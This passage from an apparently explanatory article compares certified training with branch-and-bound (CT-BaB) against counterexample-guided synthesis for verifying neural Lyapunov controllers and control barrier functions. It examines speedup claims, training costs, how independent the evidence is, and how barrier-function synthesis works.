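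The method also worked on two systems for which Yang and colleagues had no model to compare. On the cart-pole, it certified a region 36 times the size of Wu and colleagues', and verification took 68 seconds, or 2.7 with the boxes loaded. On PVTOL, the vertical take-off drone, training succeeded on the correct region, where Wu and colleagues' method had failed. Verification took 109 seconds, or 16 with the boxes loaded.

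The verification times are not directly comparable because the certified regions differ in size. A larger region contains more states where the verifier has to show that V decreases, and Shi and colleagues attribute the timeout on the lidar quadrotor to this. But a larger region also leaves less of the box where the verifier has to show that V is at least ρ. CT-BaB has a fairly clear advantage on the ordinary quadrotor, where its model was faster to verify despite its larger region, even without the boxes saved from training. With lidar, CT-BaB's model took longer than the CEGIS model when both started from the whole region, and its 0.8-hour proof depended on the saved boxes.

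### Five times faster, or eighty?

Li and colleagues give no source in their tutorial for the claim that the quadrotor was 5 times faster to verify. The number most likely comes from the first version of the CT-BaB paper, where Shi and colleagues claim in the abstract that verification is "more than 5X faster" on the same system. In that version, they reduced the verification time from 1.1 hours to 11.5 minutes, a factor of 5.7.

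The 2026 version reports that verification takes 144 seconds when it starts from the whole region, about 27 times faster than for the CEGIS model. With the training boxes loaded, it takes 49 seconds, which gives the paper's headline speedup of 80 times. Training did improve between the versions. For a region of the same size, linear bounds now prove 95.6 per cent of the quadrotor's training boxes without further splitting, up from 88.2 per cent.

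But some of the gain may come from a faster verifier or computer. Verifying CT-BaB's pendulum model with the looser torque limit took 32 seconds in the 2024 version and 12.4 seconds in the 2026 version. For path tracking with the looser limit, the time fell from 31 to 19.2 seconds. Shi and colleagues explained in 2024 that training could not reduce these times much further, because they were largely start-up time and work too small to fill the GPU. The times for the CEGIS models are identical in both versions, which suggests that nobody measured them again.

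The factor of 5.7 is therefore a safer estimate of how much certified training helps on this quadrotor. In the 2024 comparison, the two pendulum models took almost the same time, 32 and 33 seconds, so there is less reason to suspect that one method had a faster setup. Loading the boxes is a separate improvement that cut the quadrotor's time to about a third in 2026.

### The cost moves into training

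Certified training shortens verification but can make training take much longer. Training the quadrotor controller took 1.5 hours, compared with 8.1 minutes for the CEGIS version. Shi and colleagues report the times below, where CT-BaB's verification loads the boxes from training.

| System | CT-BaB, training | CEGIS, total | CT-BaB, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.7 min | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
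| Pendulum, angle only | 11.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking | 3.3 min | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.5 hours | 1.24 hours | 1.51 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 2.0 hours | 9.02 hours | 2.8 hours |

For the ordinary quadrotor, CT-BaB takes about 20 per cent longer in total than CEGIS but certifies a much larger region. For the lidar version, it takes less than a third as long as CEGIS. Without the loaded boxes, the lidar run would have taken more than 14 hours in total and still produced no proof.

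How much the saving matters depends on how often one has to repeat each stage. Yang and colleagues' search for the largest possible ρ, for example, calls the verifier several times on the same weights, so a model that is quick to verify saves time at each call. Failed training runs reduce the saving, because restarting training on the quadrotor takes another hour and a half with CT-BaB, compared with eight minutes with CEGIS.

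The extra training time comes largely from the growing number of boxes. On the pendulum with the looser torque limit, CT-BaB made only about 10,600 cuts and ended with 68,686 boxes. Tightening the torque limit to 1.02 times mgl raised the final number to 2.3 million and the training time to 11 minutes, although the pendulum still had the same two state variables. The ordinary quadrotor ended with 29 million boxes. Storing their limits takes about 1.4 gigabytes at standard precision, and the program never reached the maximum number of boxes that Shi and colleagues had set to limit memory use.

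The number of training boxes can understate how hard the remaining proof is. The lidar quadrotor, which has eight state variables and is the largest system in the paper, ended training with 20 million boxes, fewer than the ordinary quadrotor. About 1.2 million of them were still unproved. To finish the proof, α,β-CROWN had to examine 2.7 billion boxes, more than 2,000 for each unproved one, even though loading the training boxes had already saved part of the work.

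Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, like earlier work on CEGIS, they tested only low-dimensional systems. They suggest continuing to train if the final proof fails, but accept that the method may still fail on a system with too many state variables. One idea for larger systems is to split the range of values inside the networks during training, as well as the box of states.

### Who has tested it?

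The evidence comes mainly from one circle of researchers. Huan Zhang co-wrote the CT-BaB paper, the CEGIS work that serves as its baseline, the two-stage method with Zubov's theorem, and the tutorial. Three of the six people who wrote the CEGIS baseline paper also worked on CT-BaB. People who helped develop the baseline are unlikely to have misunderstood it. However, they also know how to tune their own method, and nobody outside the group has checked how well that method works.

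The closest thing to a second test comes from Li and colleagues, who reran CT-BaB for their 2025 paper on the two-stage method and found it unreliable on several systems. The CT-BaB paper's tables give one result per system, so they do not show how often a run fails. The 2026 version of CT-BaB may be more reliable. Haoyu Li had become a co-author of CT-BaB by then, so the two papers are not independent.

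The annual verification contest does not fill this gap, because it does not compare its CT-BaB quadrotor controller with one trained by CEGIS.

Li and colleagues' two-stage method still uses CEGIS as its second stage, so certified training has not displaced CEGIS even among these authors. Their method certifies a cart-pole region with an average volume of 306, compared with the 1.35 reported in CT-BaB's paper. CT-BaB could not have reached that size, because its fixed box for the cart-pole has a volume of only 16. But the proof for the larger region took 21 hours, while CT-BaB's took about a minute. Li and colleagues' method lets the training region grow, while CT-BaB makes a fixed region quick to verify.

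### Is CT-BaB still a form of CEGIS?

CT-BaB broadly follows the CEGIS loop, but it trains on boxes of states instead of individual states, and it uses unproved boxes in place of counterexamples. An unproved box may contain no violation, because the bound may be too loose. Such a box would be a false alarm in CEGIS, but it is useful in certified training, which also aims to tighten loose bounds.

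CT-BaB also trains on ordinary counterexamples. In each box, a gradient attack takes ten steps towards the worst violation, and the second term of the loss penalises whatever it finds. Shi and colleagues include this term to remove most real violations quickly, so that training on the certified bounds can deal with the rest. The term also helps produce a model with no known violations when some boxes are still unproved at the end of training. α,β-CROWN may then be able to verify that model with more splitting.

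In this sense the method is a hybrid, but the certified bound counts 10,000 times as much in the loss as the attack term. The bound is also never smaller than a violation the attack finds in the same box, so the attack term contributes very little to the loss directly. All the main results use both terms, so the verification times alone don't show the effect of each.

Small boxes also make the attack more thorough, as Li and colleagues point out in the tutorial. In the one-parameter example with k = 0.59, the condition fails only if |x| is above about 0.99, so an attack with 100 random starts in the whole box could miss the violation. If the training boxes are 0.01 wide, the last one runs from 0.99 to 1 and every state inside it is a counterexample, so an attack that starts once in each box is certain to find one.

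As with CEGIS, the guarantee comes from the final verification. A certified bound of zero or less on every training box would already be a proof, but none of the nine models in the paper achieved this during training.

### Using bounds to choose states for barrier functions

Safety research used the verifier's bounds in training before CT-BaB, but in a different way. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the bounds to choose which states to train on, rather than as the loss, and classes its method as counterexample-guided synthesis.

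A control barrier function h is a barrier function that does not depend on one particular controller. At every state in the safe set, at least one allowed control input must keep h from falling too fast. For a plant whose equations have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is

max over allowed u of [ ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ] ≥ −αh(x).

The expression in brackets is linear in u, so if the allowed inputs form a box or another shape with flat faces, the expression reaches its highest value at a corner. The verifier therefore has to consider only the corners, of which there are finitely many. Once engineers have such a function, they can use it as a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones while the system runs.

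The loop starts by training on states spread evenly over the region. After a set number of training passes, the verifier cuts the region into coarse boxes and checks that h is negative at all forbidden states and that the barrier condition holds at the others. It splits the boxes that fail until they reach a minimum size, then adds to the training set the centres of those that still fail. Training resumes on the larger set, and the loop repeats until the proof succeeds or a set number of rounds run out. The proof is not guaranteed to succeed.

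The centre of an unproved box may satisfy the stability condition, and training can then stall, as the one-parameter example shows. With k = 0.6, interval arithmetic cannot prove the condition on the box from 0.98 to 1. At the centre, 0.99, the factor is 0.89 and the condition holds. A loss that penalises only violations is zero there, so adding this state changes nothing and the next round fails in the same place. A certified loss on the same box would be positive and would push k upwards. Requiring a margin at each sampled state would also help, though the researcher would again have to choose its size.

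The method grew out of Wang's (2023) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Wang designed the loss to make the safe set as large as possible, tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional navigation task, and reports a larger safe set than earlier neural barrier functions gave. Wang compared safe sets on small problems, so the results do not show whether the trained functions would also be faster to verify on a system as large as the quadrotor.

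The tools for training barrier functions directly on certified bounds have since become available. The barrier condition involves the gradient of h, and α,β-CROWN can now bound gradients by including the gradient computation in the function it analyses. The tutorial gives a barrier condition that the verifier can check and a general certified loss for any such condition, but its only measured comparison is for quadrotor stability. Shi and colleagues expect CT-BaB to work for other safety properties but leave those experiments to future work.
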